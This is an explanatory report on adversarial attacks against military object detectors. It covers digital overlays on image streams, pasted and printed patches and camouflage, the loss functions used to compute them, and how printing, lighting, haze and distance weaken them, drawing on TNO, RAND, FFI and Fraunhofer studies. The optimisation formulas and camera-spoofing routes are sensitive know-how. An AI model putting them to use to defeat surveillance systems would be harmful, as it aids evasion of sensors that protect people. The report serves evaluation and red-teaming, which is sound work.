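# Digital and physical adversarial attacks on military perception models

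## What is attacked, and what counts as digital or physical

Military perception models are trained programs that find or label objects such as vehicles, aircraft and people in drone video, satellite pictures and the output of ground cameras. Armed forces want them because a few operators have to watch many camera streams, and searching by eye for a small or camouflaged vehicle is tiring. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its input that makes it err. The US standards body, NIST (2025), classes attacks that alter the input of an already trained model as "evasion". According to NIST, two groups independently found an effective method for computing such attacks against neural networks in 2013. Attacks with printed objects came later, including eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier.

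Military users need to know whether a given model is good enough to rely on. The tests used as evidence differ greatly in what they change and in what a real attacker would have to do, and the terminology tends to obscure these differences.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

Most of the experiments concern object detectors. An object detector takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a position, width, height and class label such as "truck". Some detectors also output a confidence for each possible class and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object at all (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, 2024). Both kinds of score run from 0 to 1. Recent versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors used in many of these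 experiments, no longer compute objectness. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB therefore attacked the highest class score instead.

A detector produces far more boxes than are useful. Software discards any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one and any box that scores below a threshold the user sets. The remaining boxes go to the operator or the next program.

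In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) photographed a car in a side street from the tenth floor of a building. Their detector, a version of YOLO that they had trained to find cars from above, gave the car an objectness score of 0.914, which was above the 0.5 threshold for appearing in the output. When they laid printed strips on the ground around the car, the score fell to 0.288. The car was still in plain view, but the detector no longer listed it, so an operator working from the list alone would have had no entry for it.

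A threshold of 0.25 would have kept that car. When the same team fixed printed patterns to car roofs in a car park, the scores of two cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, and a threshold of 0.35 would have kept only the second. Users cannot simply lower the threshold until every car is detected, because low-scoring boxes also include sheds, shadows and rubble.

### Missed targets and false targets

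The car in the side street is a missed target, or false negative. The opposite error is a false target, or false positive, where the detector draws a box where there is no target. Nguyen and colleagues call attacks that cause these errors vanishing and fabrication, respectively. They add a third aim, mislabelling, in which the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong class, such as reporting a rocket launcher as a lorry.

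Attackers can use adversarial patches, adversarial camouflage or decoys. An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern, often a square or a strip, whose colours a program has adjusted step by step to make the model err. Adversarial camouflage is a computed pattern that covers most of a vehicle, a garment or a net. The Fraunhofer pattern, for example, covers all of a person's clothing with angular cells in woodland, desert or night colours. A decoy is an object, such as a dummy tank, that its owner wants the detector to report as a target, and making one requires no computation.

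The same adversarial object can cause both false positives and false negatives. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a RAND Corporation project, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues inserted patches into overhead images. The same patch produced many false boxes inside it and, in some images, also caused the detector to miss real vehicles outside it. They point out that such a patch would be a poor way to hide the vehicle carrying it, since it replaces one detection with several. They also use "decoy" for any attack that causes false positives and "camouflage" for any that causes false negatives, so in this literature either word may refer to an outcome rather than an object.

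### How testers count

Attack success rate is the share of objects the detector finds without the attack but misses or mislabels with it. Other objects are excluded because an attack cannot hide an object that the detector already misses. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) counts only vehicles that the model located in the clean image, and reports the rate as undefined, not zero, when the model located none.

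A pattern can also succeed for dull reasons. It covers part of the vehicle, and any poster of that size might do the same. A size-matched control is a pattern of the same size in the same place that nobody computed to fool the model, and Shrestha and colleagues subtract its result:

net success = success rate with the attack − success rate with the control

The decal was computed using the internals of the RetinaNet detector. Against that detector, the attack succeeded on 5.3% of the vehicles and the control on 3.4%. The difference is 1.9 percentage points, so nearly two thirds of the small effect came from having something on the roof.

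Mean average precision (mAP) measures the performance of the detector, not the attack. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual calculation. A predicted box is correct if its label is right and it overlaps a real object by more than a set proportion; otherwise it is a false positive. A real object with no matching box is a miss. The tester ranks all boxes by confidence and works down the list, calculating at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over classes is mAP. Some testers require an overlap of 0.5, while others average over increasingly strict thresholds up to 0.95, which gives lower figures for the same detector.

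False boxes lower mAP, as misses do, so a fall in mAP need not mean that the detector has missed more objects. Hartnett and colleagues pasted a small patch into drone images of a military utility vehicle, the Humvee, and mAP dropped from 0.71 to 0.14. A patch of the same size that was not computed to fool the detector left mAP at 0.71, so covering alone did not cause the drop. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, which means the detector still put boxes on almost as many of the vehicles, though perhaps with low scores. Most of the drop in mAP therefore seems to have come from false boxes.

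### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and usually its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost none of this, though under NIST's definition they may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An attacker without the real model can compute a pattern against a substitute model, and the pattern may also work on the real one.

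White-box tests are common because they show the worst case. White-box access is more plausible when a force has built its detector on a public one, an example Du and colleagues give. An attacker could also gain access through an insider in a joint project, theft over a network, or reverse engineering of captured equipment. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, mentions all three of these routes.

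Van Lier and colleagues note that an attacker who has computed an attack no longer needs the model to carry it out. The attacker still needs a way to change the model's input, which depends on the kind of attack.

### Editing the stream, pasting a pattern, building the object

The word "digital" covers two different activities. One is tampering with image data on its way from the sensor to the model. The other is a laboratory shortcut in which a researcher pastes a picture of a pattern into stored images to see what effect the physical pattern might have. In a physical attack, a real sensor records an object that somebody has made and placed in the scene.

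Van Lier and colleagues studied an attack that is possible only by the first route. They computed a faint overlay for the whole frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, and added it to recorded video of military and civilian vehicles at 1,000 to 4,500 metres. An overlay computed from vehicles at 1,500 metres cut mAP at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. They call the overlay a "patch", but it covers the sky and ground as well as the vehicle, so an attacker could not print it or paint it on the vehicle. To use it, an attacker must get into the camera, the data link or the processor.

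An attacker with that access does not need to make subtle changes. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased road users from a traffic camera's video by replacing each one with background from an earlier frame, and report success in 94.48% of frames. That result has little to do with any weakness in the detector, since a human watching the edited video would also see an empty road. The method needs a nearly stationary camera, so it would not transfer directly to a drone. It also requires unauthorised access to the video stream or the roadside computer. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) gives an example of what such access can involve, in which a tool on the network between a car's camera and its driver-assistance computer briefly halts the camera, sends a prepared false frame and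 restarts the camera. The attacker has to intercept that link at least once for every new video stream.

Encryption and access controls protect military links, and van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack of this sort generally unlikely, though severe. Hartnett and colleagues are more dismissive, arguing that an adversary inside the network could probably do far more damage by other means than by adding noise to images. They make an exception for cases where one service collects the images and another processes them, because an intruder could alter the images in transit.

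Pasting requires no such break-in. The researcher needs stored images, a model to run and a program that puts the pattern on the vehicle in each image. In an early military example, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) laid patches over large military assets in aerial images and concluded that they were a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. Du and colleagues observe that nobody had printed those patches or photographed them from the air. The Fraunhofer team also tested its camouflage only digitally, by replacing the clothes of computer-generated people with the pattern, and left physical tests to future work.

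Both are attempts at what NIST calls a physically realizable attack, one that someone could feasibly carry out in the physical world. Testing a pattern by pasting it into an image does not show whether it would work there, because the test leaves out printing, weather and most of the loss of fine detail with distance. Shrestha and colleagues describe such tests as implying a physical claim, that an operator could stick the pattern on a vehicle and the model would fail.

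A physical attack requires access to the vehicle or the ground beside it before the sensor passes over. This is the easiest kind of access for a force that wants to hide its own vehicles. It needs no contact with the enemy's network, only paint, vinyl or cloth and some idea of which model the enemy runs. Du and colleagues tested such attacks with printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and strips 3.2 metres long on the ground. When they digitally pasted the patterns into images of the side street, the strips lowered objectness by 81% on average, compared with 71% for the roof patches. In the physical tests, the roof patch did better on both cars where they tried the strips.

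*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the same reversal. However, its patch dimensions and its range of physical scores for the roof patch, 0.197 to 0.343 of the original objectness, are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as separate trials.

### Why the kind of test matters for a decision

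A red team plays the enemy against its own side's system to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. The US military research agency DARPA is setting up a red team for AI under its SABER programme, to assess autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA writes in its programme description, *SABER*, that researchers usually test adversarial attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems therefore remain largely unknown.

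In an acceptance decision, an authority decides whether a system may enter service, perhaps only for certain uses. A single attack success rate can lead to the wrong decision. If a 95% success rate comes from edited video, the sensible response may be to protect the data link, and retraining the detector could take a year without fixing the vulnerability. If the same rate comes from digitally pasted patches, the authority may reject a useful model over a threat that nobody can build. Hartnett and colleagues had patches that worked when pasted into images, including their own desert footage. When they drove a Jeep through that desert with printed versions on its roof, they found no frame in which the patches worked.

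The desert trial does not show that printed patterns are harmless, though an authority that had read only that result might conclude so. The team tried one method of attack and allowed for changes of scale when computing only one of the patches. Du and colleagues, filming from 40 and 60 metres with patterns fitted to the places where they would be used, pushed the scores for real cars below the threshold.

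## Experiments that alter digital images

A pattern is more likely to keep working after a change of scale if its makers allowed for one when they computed it. Most of the patterns in the digital experiments come from the same kind of calculation.

### Computing a pattern

The calculation usually starts from a patch of random colours. A program places the patch in a set of training images, runs the detector on them and works out which small colour change to each pixel of the patch would lower the detector's scores. It makes those changes and repeats the process many times. The detector stays fixed throughout, whereas ordinary training would adjust it to fit the images.

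For a patch that somebody might print, the program typically tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(P) = average over x and t of S(x, t(P)) + α · N(P) + β · V(P)

P is the pattern, x is a training image and t is a random change to the pattern, such as a rotation. S is the detector's highest objectness score anywhere in the image with the changed pattern pasted in. N penalises colours that printers cannot reproduce, and V penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights α and β set how much the penalties count. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* and Woo and Lee both use S, N and V.

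S is the highest score because a single surviving box keeps a vehicle on the operator's list. S is computed from one detector, so a low value of L is no evidence of how the pattern would do against another. N and V only roughly approximate the effects of printing and photography, so a pattern can do well on both and still fail on a real roof.

The averaging over t is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because earlier patterns often stopped working when the viewpoint or light changed slightly. Their program draws new random sizes, rotations and brightness levels at every step, so the pattern has to work on average across all of them. They attacked image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and tried to produce a wrong label chosen in advance. The attack succeeded 96.4%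 of the time on 1,000 flat pictures, each tested under 1,000 random changes, and 83.4% of the time on computer models of ten objects seen from random viewpoints. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for views outside the range the attacker chose, and they note that a wider range generally requires a stronger change to the object. A good average can also hide failures within the range. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports that the attack still failed under some transformations after averaging, and proposes computing the pattern against the worst transformation instead.

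Saying that a pattern "uses expectation over transformation" means little without giving the range of sizes, angles and lighting. The aircraft patches in the 2020 Dutch study were rotated through a full circle during the calculation, since a parked aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, and the resulting designs were mostly circular. The Fraunhofer patches for people were rotated by at most 30 degrees either way, which is reasonable for people standing up but far too little for aircraft. Adding more variation can also make a patch worse, as Woo and Lee found when they included simulated weather in the calculation.

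### A faint overlay at 1,000 to 4,500 metres

Of the digital experiments, the TNO study uses the most military material. Van Lier and colleagues published it in November 2024, using a public database made for research on automatic target recognition. The database contains recordings of seven Soviet-designed military vehicles, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, as well as a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove round a circle 100 metres across so that the cameras saw it from every side, and repeated this at ranges 500 metres apart. One camera recorded visible light by day, and another recorded mid-wave infrared, in which warm surfaces stand out, by day and by night.

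The team trained a YOLOv3 detector on these recordings and then computed a single overlay to stop it from detecting anything. In daytime infrared, an overlay limited to 4 brightness steps out of 255 cut mAP from 0.59 to 0.39 but left recall, the share of vehicles detected, at about 0.7. At 6 steps, mAP was 0.16 and recall was 0.37. At 8 steps, mAP fell to 0.03 and recall to 0.04. The overlay became easier to see from 9 steps upwards, so the team chose a limit of 8.

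For the range test, they used only daytime infrared. They computed the overlay from vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at the seven other ranges. At 1,000 metres mAP fell from 0.86 to 0.09, and at 4,000 metres from 0.40 to 0.01. The overlay was least effective at 2,500 metres, where mAP fell from 0.69 to 0.15. At 4,500 metres mAP fell by 100%, but it was only 0.10 without the attack.

The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% in this test, but the results for the individual ranges have a median of 89.9% and a mean of 88.6%. This report uses the lower figures, which still indicate a very effective attack.

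Van Lier and colleagues also tested whether any faint noise would have the same effect. Random noise of the same strength reduced mAP by less than 1% on average. As a stricter control, they shuffled the pixels of the computed overlay, which kept their values but destroyed their arrangement. This reduced mAP by 16%, so most, but not all, of the overlay's effect came from the arrangement.

In a second test, they computed the overlay from only the BMP-2 and the SUV and applied it to the other seven vehicles. In daytime infrared, it cut mAP by 97% on average and reduced the T-72's score from 0.79 to 0.00. They repeated the test with a new detector and overlay for each of the other two kinds of recording. The average cuts were 87% for night-time infrared and 75% for visible light, where the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.41.

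The overlays were much less effective when moved from one kind of recording to another. The table gives the average reduction in mAP for each combination.

| Overlay computed on | Tested on infrared, day | Tested on infrared, night | Tested on visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each kind of recording had its own detector, so these figures reflect changes in both imagery and model, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Either way, if a force runs infrared and visible cameras side by side, an intruder would probably need a separate overlay for each.

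The software adds the overlay after the camera has formed the image, so the overlay has the same size and sharpness in pixels whether the vehicle is near or far. The range result is therefore not evidence that an adversarial pattern painted on a tank would work throughout the range from 1 to 4.5 kilometres. By the geometry that van Lier and colleagues use to draw their boxes, a vehicle's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so a vehicle at 4,500 metres covers about a twentieth of the image area that it covers at 1,000 metres. A painted pattern would shrink with the vehicle until its details ran together. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that overlays meant to work on every image were not inherently robust to such transformations, which the TNO overlay did not undergo.

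The study applied its overlay digitally and did not test a printed version. The results imply that an intruder with access to a military image feed and a copy of the detector would not need to know in advance how far away the vehicles will be or which types will appear. The attack would leave some traces. The overlay adds fine-grained detail that camera optics might not produce, which could show up in a frequency analysis or in larger compressed files. An operator might also become suspicious if the detector suddenly reported no vehicles on a busy road. The recordings contain no rain or haze, and the team did not test newer detectors or systems that find targets by their movement.

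### Patches pasted onto aircraft, ships and cars

Pasted patches are closer to what a force in the field could do, and military researchers were testing them by 2020. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, co-written by a member of the Dutch defence ministry, addresses the difficulty of covering large assets such as aircraft with nets. It presents patches as a defence against drone surveillance, but the test images were Google Earth and satellite images of aircraft on the ground. The detector was YOLOv2, already an old model at the time.

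The team compared five arrangements, each with a control patch of random noise of the same size and in the same place. The "large" patch was a fifth as wide and as tall as the box around the aircraft and covered 4% of its area, while the "small" patch was a tenth as wide and as tall and covered 1%. The scores are average precision in percent.

| Patch | With noise control | With computed patch | Difference |
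|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.6 | 5.6 | 47.0 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 | 56.2 |
| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 95.4 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| Small and less colourful, on the aircraft | 94.3 | 77.4 | 16.9 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 | 15.7 |

The large patch lowered the detector's score the most, but in the control test, noise of the same size removed almost half of the score. The small patch gained more from its computed pattern than the large one did. In the fourth row, muting the colours removed most of the patch's effect, which matters to anyone who also wants to hide from people. When den Hollander and colleagues shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, it beat noise by 23.6 points, less than half the advantage of the patch computed for that size.

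The team counted whatever the detector found in the unaltered images as correct, so its score without a patch was 100% by definition. Like an attack success rate, this scoring excludes aircraft that the detector missed even without a patch, but it doesn't measure how good the detector was. The team didn't print any patches, but expected printed ones to have a similar effect, citing earlier experiments in which people held or wore printed patterns in front of cameras. That was a long extrapolation, from a person near a camera to an aircraft seen from far above.

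In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) attacked classifiers that label a photograph of a ship as military or civilian. Their results therefore do not show whether a detector would find the ship. They trained a second neural network to fill a marked area of a frigate's side with a pattern that would make the classifier label the ship as civilian. To imitate paint, the team blurred the edges of the area and made the pattern slightly transparent.

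The experiment used six photographs of frigates. One computed pattern, made against a classifier trained on frigates and cruise ships, fooled that classifier on five of the six. The same pattern had no effect on three classifiers trained on a much wider range of ships. A pattern made against a classifier with the wider training fooled one of the narrowly trained classifiers on one of the six photographs. As controls, a checkerboard and pieces of cruise ships filled the same areas as the patterns, and all the classifiers still confidently labelled the frigates military.

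Løkken and colleagues then computed a pattern against four classifiers at once, aiming only to lower their confidence. Each classifier labelled at least two of the frigates civilian and at least one military. Because the researchers used all four to compute the pattern, the test does not show how it would affect an unknown classifier. Six photographs are also too few to estimate a misclassification rate, and the researchers did not paint the pattern on a ship. The conference volume *Artificial Intelligence for Security and Defence Applications III* (2025) includes a later paper on the subject, "Anti-AI camouflage for naval vessels".

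Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, computed 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone footage taken at many heights and angles. The patches reduced the vehicle detector's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, from 0.55 to 0.38 on average. Van Etten also trained a second detector to find the patches themselves, using ten of the 24 as examples. It scored 0.68 on average across the whole set, and most of the patches were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them. A separate model detected ten older patches, some of them from the Dutch aircraft study, almost without error after training on those same ten.

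Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect. The patch detector mostly missed two black and white patches, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, and Van Etten suspects that they looked too unlike the training examples. A defender who relies on a patch detector therefore needs training examples that resemble the attacker's patches. Nobody printed the study's patches either, and many were translucent, which is easy to produce in software but much harder on a real vehicle. The study also has no size-matched controls, so some of the large, opaque patches' advantage may have come from simply covering the vehicle.

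### Work from 2025 and 2026

The detectors in all three studies are now outdated. Recent studies use newer models, and some aim to produce patterns that an army might actually wear.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a Fraunhofer study of June 2026, builds its pattern from coloured cells instead of choosing every pixel freely. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of points, and each cell contains the places closest to its point. The team scattered 256 points, gave each a colour from a fixed camouflage palette and let the program move only the points. The result resembles the angular "splinter" camouflage that armies already use. The controls are random Voronoi patterns in the same colours, so the comparison is fair.

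When the team pasted the pattern as a square onto people in ordinary photographs, it lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than the controls did. The pattern had a much larger effect as clothing on computer-generated people. In the night palette, the detector scored 0.70 with random cells and 0.26 with computed ones, and the other four palettes gave drops of 0.32 to 0.36. The clothing probably had a larger effect because it covers more of the person and because the program had computed this version for clothing.

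The pattern also worked on other versions of YOLO, with an average drop of about 0.37 across four generations. All of these versions are related to the model the team used to compute the pattern, so the result is weaker evidence about an unknown military detector than it may appear. Recolouring a finished pattern with a different palette removed nearly all of its effect, so a unit could not reuse a woodland design by reprinting it in desert colours. Changing one colour slightly reduced the effect much less, by at most 0.17. The team did not print any patterns, so it is unknown whether fading, mud or evening light would matter as much.

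In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) limited the patterns on computer-generated vehicles to a fixed palette and restricted their fineness and coverage. These limits made the patterns more practical but less effective. The researchers did not make physical versions of the patterns.

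Other recent experiments measure how well an attack transfers to a model that the attacker has never seen. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that patches computed on larger models transferred better than those computed on smaller ones. Many current detectors use transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, whereas older convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods. *Vision transformers the threat of realistic adversarial patches* (2025), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, reports that patches made for convolutional networks also work on transformers, although their effectiveness depends strongly on how the transformer was trained. By contrast, the attacks that Winter, Martini and colleagues tested in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training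 Strategies for Object Detection* (2026), a study with European Defence Fund money, transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors.

The two results can both be right. Winter and colleagues excluded patches and studied changes to the image data itself, most of them faint and spread over the whole frame, whereas a patch is conspicuous and can be as strong as its maker likes. A force that replaces its detector with a transformer may gain some protection against an intruder in the data link, but it should not count on the same protection against printed patterns.

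### Choosing designs and checking software changes

Digital tests are cheap, and a team can repeat them exactly. If a pasted patch defeats a detector and a control patch of the same size does not, the detector has a weakness, which its owner can discover before paying for printed patches or a test range. Digital tests can also narrow down a long list of designs. For instance, the table of aircraft patches gives a good reason to try a small colourful patch before a muted one. Digital results should not be used to choose the final design, however, because the arrangement that worked best on screen for Woo and Lee did not work best in print.

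The most useful military application may be checking whether an update has made a detector worse. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeatedly computed patches against a person detector, retrained it on images containing those patches, and computed new patches against the retrained model. Retraining helped against the original patches, but the new ones still worked. In the simplest version of the experiment, the new patches lowered the models' average precision by an average of 0.10 more than plain grey squares did.

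An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have distinguished the updated models in that version, because their scores on clean images stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 from round to round. When the team retrained with three patches at a time but used only the latest ones, the new model did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set fixed this problem.

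After every update, a tester therefore needs both the old patches, to catch weaknesses that have come back, and new ones computed against the updated model. The new patches are easy to leave out because the old ones are already available and a good result against them looks reassuring. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences across 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors, and found that attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass it. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for detecting cars from the air, also distinguishes existing patches from adapted ones, and judges defences by patches computed with full knowledge of them.

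A model that withstands one set of digital attacks may still fail against a better one, as many published defences have. If a patch pasted into a set of stored images hides 60% of the vehicles in them, an authority has no basis for expecting the same share of real vehicles to go unseen.

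## How printing, distance and sensors change a pattern

A patch pasted into a digital image goes almost directly to the detector. A physical patch is printed or painted on a surface and seen under the available light. Its image then passes through air, a lens, a sensor, the camera's own processing and usually some compression before software resizes the frame to fit the model. Each stage removes different information from the pattern, so a better printer can't restore the detail that haze and distance remove.

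### Ink and paint

The two penalties in the patch calculation, N and V, are attempts to allow for the first stage. N is the non-printability score. For each pixel of the pattern, the program finds the closest colour on a list of printable colours and measures how far away it is:

N(P) = sum over pixels of the distance to the nearest printable colour

A pattern made only of listed colours scores zero. V is the total variation, which compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

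V(P) = sum over pixels and colour channels of √(a² + b²)

Here a and b are the differences from those two neighbours. A plain sheet scores zero and fine speckle scores high.

Woo and Lee varied the weight on the smoothness penalty V for strips pasted around a car. The strips lowered objectness by an average of 33% with no penalty, 81% at a weight of 1, and 47% at a weight of 40, when the pattern had become almost a single colour. The comparison involved no printing, so ink cannot explain the gain from moderate smoothing. More probably, the strips covered so few pixels in the test images that speckle averaged out there too.

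The non-printability score, N, depends on an accurate list of printable colours, but that list usually does not come from the printer that will be used. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, scanned it and compared each result with the colour they had asked for. The median error was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference on which people can just notice a difference of about 1. For the worst 5% of colours, the error was about 25 or more. Average chroma, the strength of a colour, fell from 60.1 to 32.7, or by about 46%. The scanner may account for some of the error, but a designer who assumes the full range of screen colours will compute a pattern that this printer cannot reproduce.

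*DOEPatch* (2023) reports a more favorable result for patches printed on white cotton T-shirts, whose hue distributions had a similarity of about 0.82 to 0.83 to those of the digital files. It attributes this to the non-printability score. The two findings are compatible, because a strong red can fade to a dusty pink without changing hue.

Limiting a decal to printable colours does not always weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues computed pairs of decals with the same settings but different palettes, one using evenly spaced colours and the other only colours that the printer had reproduced. They tested both on rendered images. The printable decal did better against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and worse against two of four detectors. The differences between the decals were small on the detectors, where neither beat its control by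 more than 2.6 percentage points.

The team then tried other palettes against one segmentation model. Varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 made no consistent difference, and stronger colours did not help. Three random palettes, similar to the printer's in number of colours, lightness and chroma, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The choice of hues therefore seems to matter more than their number or vividness, though nobody has explained why. The team printed only the decal designed for the printer, so the comparison does not show how much effectiveness the other decal would have lost when printed.

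Combining all the practical limits reduced the success rate much more. An unrestricted 1.2-metre decal succeeded on 4.2% of vehicles against the same segmentation model. The rate fell to 0.1% when the team limited the decal's fine detail, smoothness and palette and made it resemble an ordinary cargo marking.

### Sun, glare and coloured light

The light reflected from a printed surface depends on the ink and the lighting. A glossy or wet surface adds glare, which is mostly the colour of the sun or sky. Where the total exceeds the brightest value the sensor can record, the pixels turn white (clipping), and no later processing can recover the pattern there.

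In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) placed a patch printed on ordinary paper among everyday objects indoors and fixed the camera's exposure. When they turned up the light until the image clipped, the detector did as well as it had with no patch. Dimming the light made little difference. A digital patch kept working at every brightness level when they brightened the images in software. Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so clipping outdoors is more likely when a frame contains both a sunlit roof and deep shade.

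Coloured light was harder to imitate. The printed patch worked poorly under light from blue to magenta, a range in which the digital version still worked. In one comparison the detector's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp but only 0.14 when the team recreated the lamp's effect in software, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's strength. The network that chose the software settings was trained on just 23 photographs, so a poor match between the software and the lamp may explain part of the gap. But some gap is to be expected, because an ink reflects each wavelength differently and shifting the colours of a finished photograph cannot reproduce that exactly. Low sun causes a milder version of the same problem because its light is redder, and its long shadows may also cover part of the pattern.

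Ordinary changes in daylight seem to matter less. In the side street, Du and colleagues filmed the same parked cars with roof patches in sun and in shade. The grey car kept 25.1% of its original objectness in sun and 25.5% in shade, while the white car kept 28.5% in sun and 19.7% in shade. Their car-park results don't isolate the effect of light, because different cars stood in the sun and in the shade.

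### Haze, rain and fog

Air scatters some of the light coming from a vehicle and adds light from the sky. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, model the result as:

recorded colour = C · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

Haze shrinks the difference between any two colours in a pattern by the factor e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β is larger in hazier air. If haze halves the contrast over 2 kilometres, a quarter is left at 4 kilometres. The contrast between the vehicle and the road shrinks by the same factor, so haze weakens the detector as well as the attack.

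In digital tests, simulated weather weakened the detector more than it weakened the patch. When Woo and Lee added synthetic weather to images of the side street, the detector's mAP on cars without patches fell from 56.2% to 34.2%. On cars with a computed roof patch, it rose only from 6.0% to 7.1%. The weather effects were crude. Woo and Lee simulated rain with grey streaks, some blur and a darker image, and fog with translucent white circles. Real rain also wets the vehicle, which changes its colours and adds glare. Neither Woo and Lee nor Du and colleagues report filming a printed patch in rain or fog.

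Whether including such weather when computing a patch makes it stronger depends on the measure, though both teams concluded that it does not help. Measured by objectness, Woo and Lee's roof patch got worse, with an average reduction of 54% instead of 73%. Measured by mAP, which is in the same table, the patches computed with weather were stronger in all three placements, whether or not the test images had weather in them. For the roof patch in clear images, the detector's mAP was 4.1% instead of 6.0%. False boxes also lower mAP, so these results do not necessarily mean that more cars disappeared.

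### Distance

How large a panel appears in the image depends on the lens, the sensor and the range:

size in pixels = f × L / d

A panel of length L at range d spans fL/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels (the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one sensor pixel). With an f of 10,000 pixels, a panel 2 metres long spans 20 pixels at 1,000 metres and 4 pixels at 5,000 metres.

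Whether a pattern's detail survives depends on how many of its texels, the small squares that make up the digital design, fall within one image pixel. Shrestha and colleagues calculate this as:

texels per image pixel = R × g / s

The number of texels per pixel is Rg/s, where R is the number of texels across the pattern, s is its width in metres and g is the ground sample distance, the length on the ground that one pixel covers. The decal had 256 texels across 2 metres, so at 0.056 metres per pixel there are 256 × 0.056 / 2 = 7.17 texels per pixel. The decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image, so the model receives its 65,536 texels as roughly 1,300 pixels.

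A camera needs at least two pixels per repeat to record a repeating pattern, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. At 0.056 metres per pixel, it therefore loses any detail that repeats at intervals shorter than about 11 centimetres. The table applies the same arithmetic to the 2-metre decal at longer ranges. Its first row matches the simulated drone camera that Shrestha and colleagues used, looking straight down from 40 metres.

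| Focal length (pixels) | Range | Ground per pixel | Decal width in image | Texels per pixel | Finest repeat recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 711 | 40 m | 0.056 m | 36 pixels | 7.2 | 11 cm |
| 10,000 | 1,000 m | 0.1 m | 20 pixels | 12.8 | 20 cm |
| 10,000 | 2,000 m | 0.2 m | 10 pixels | 25.6 | 40 cm |
| 10,000 | 5,000 m | 0.5 m | 4 pixels | 64 | 1 m |

These are best cases, since they assume a perfect lens, still air and a steady camera. A range in metres means little by itself, because the decal's size in the image also depends on the lens, and an attacker seldom knows which lens the enemy will use. At 1,000 metres, the camera with the long lens is 25 times as far away as the small drone at 40 metres, yet the decal is more than half as wide in its image as in the drone's.

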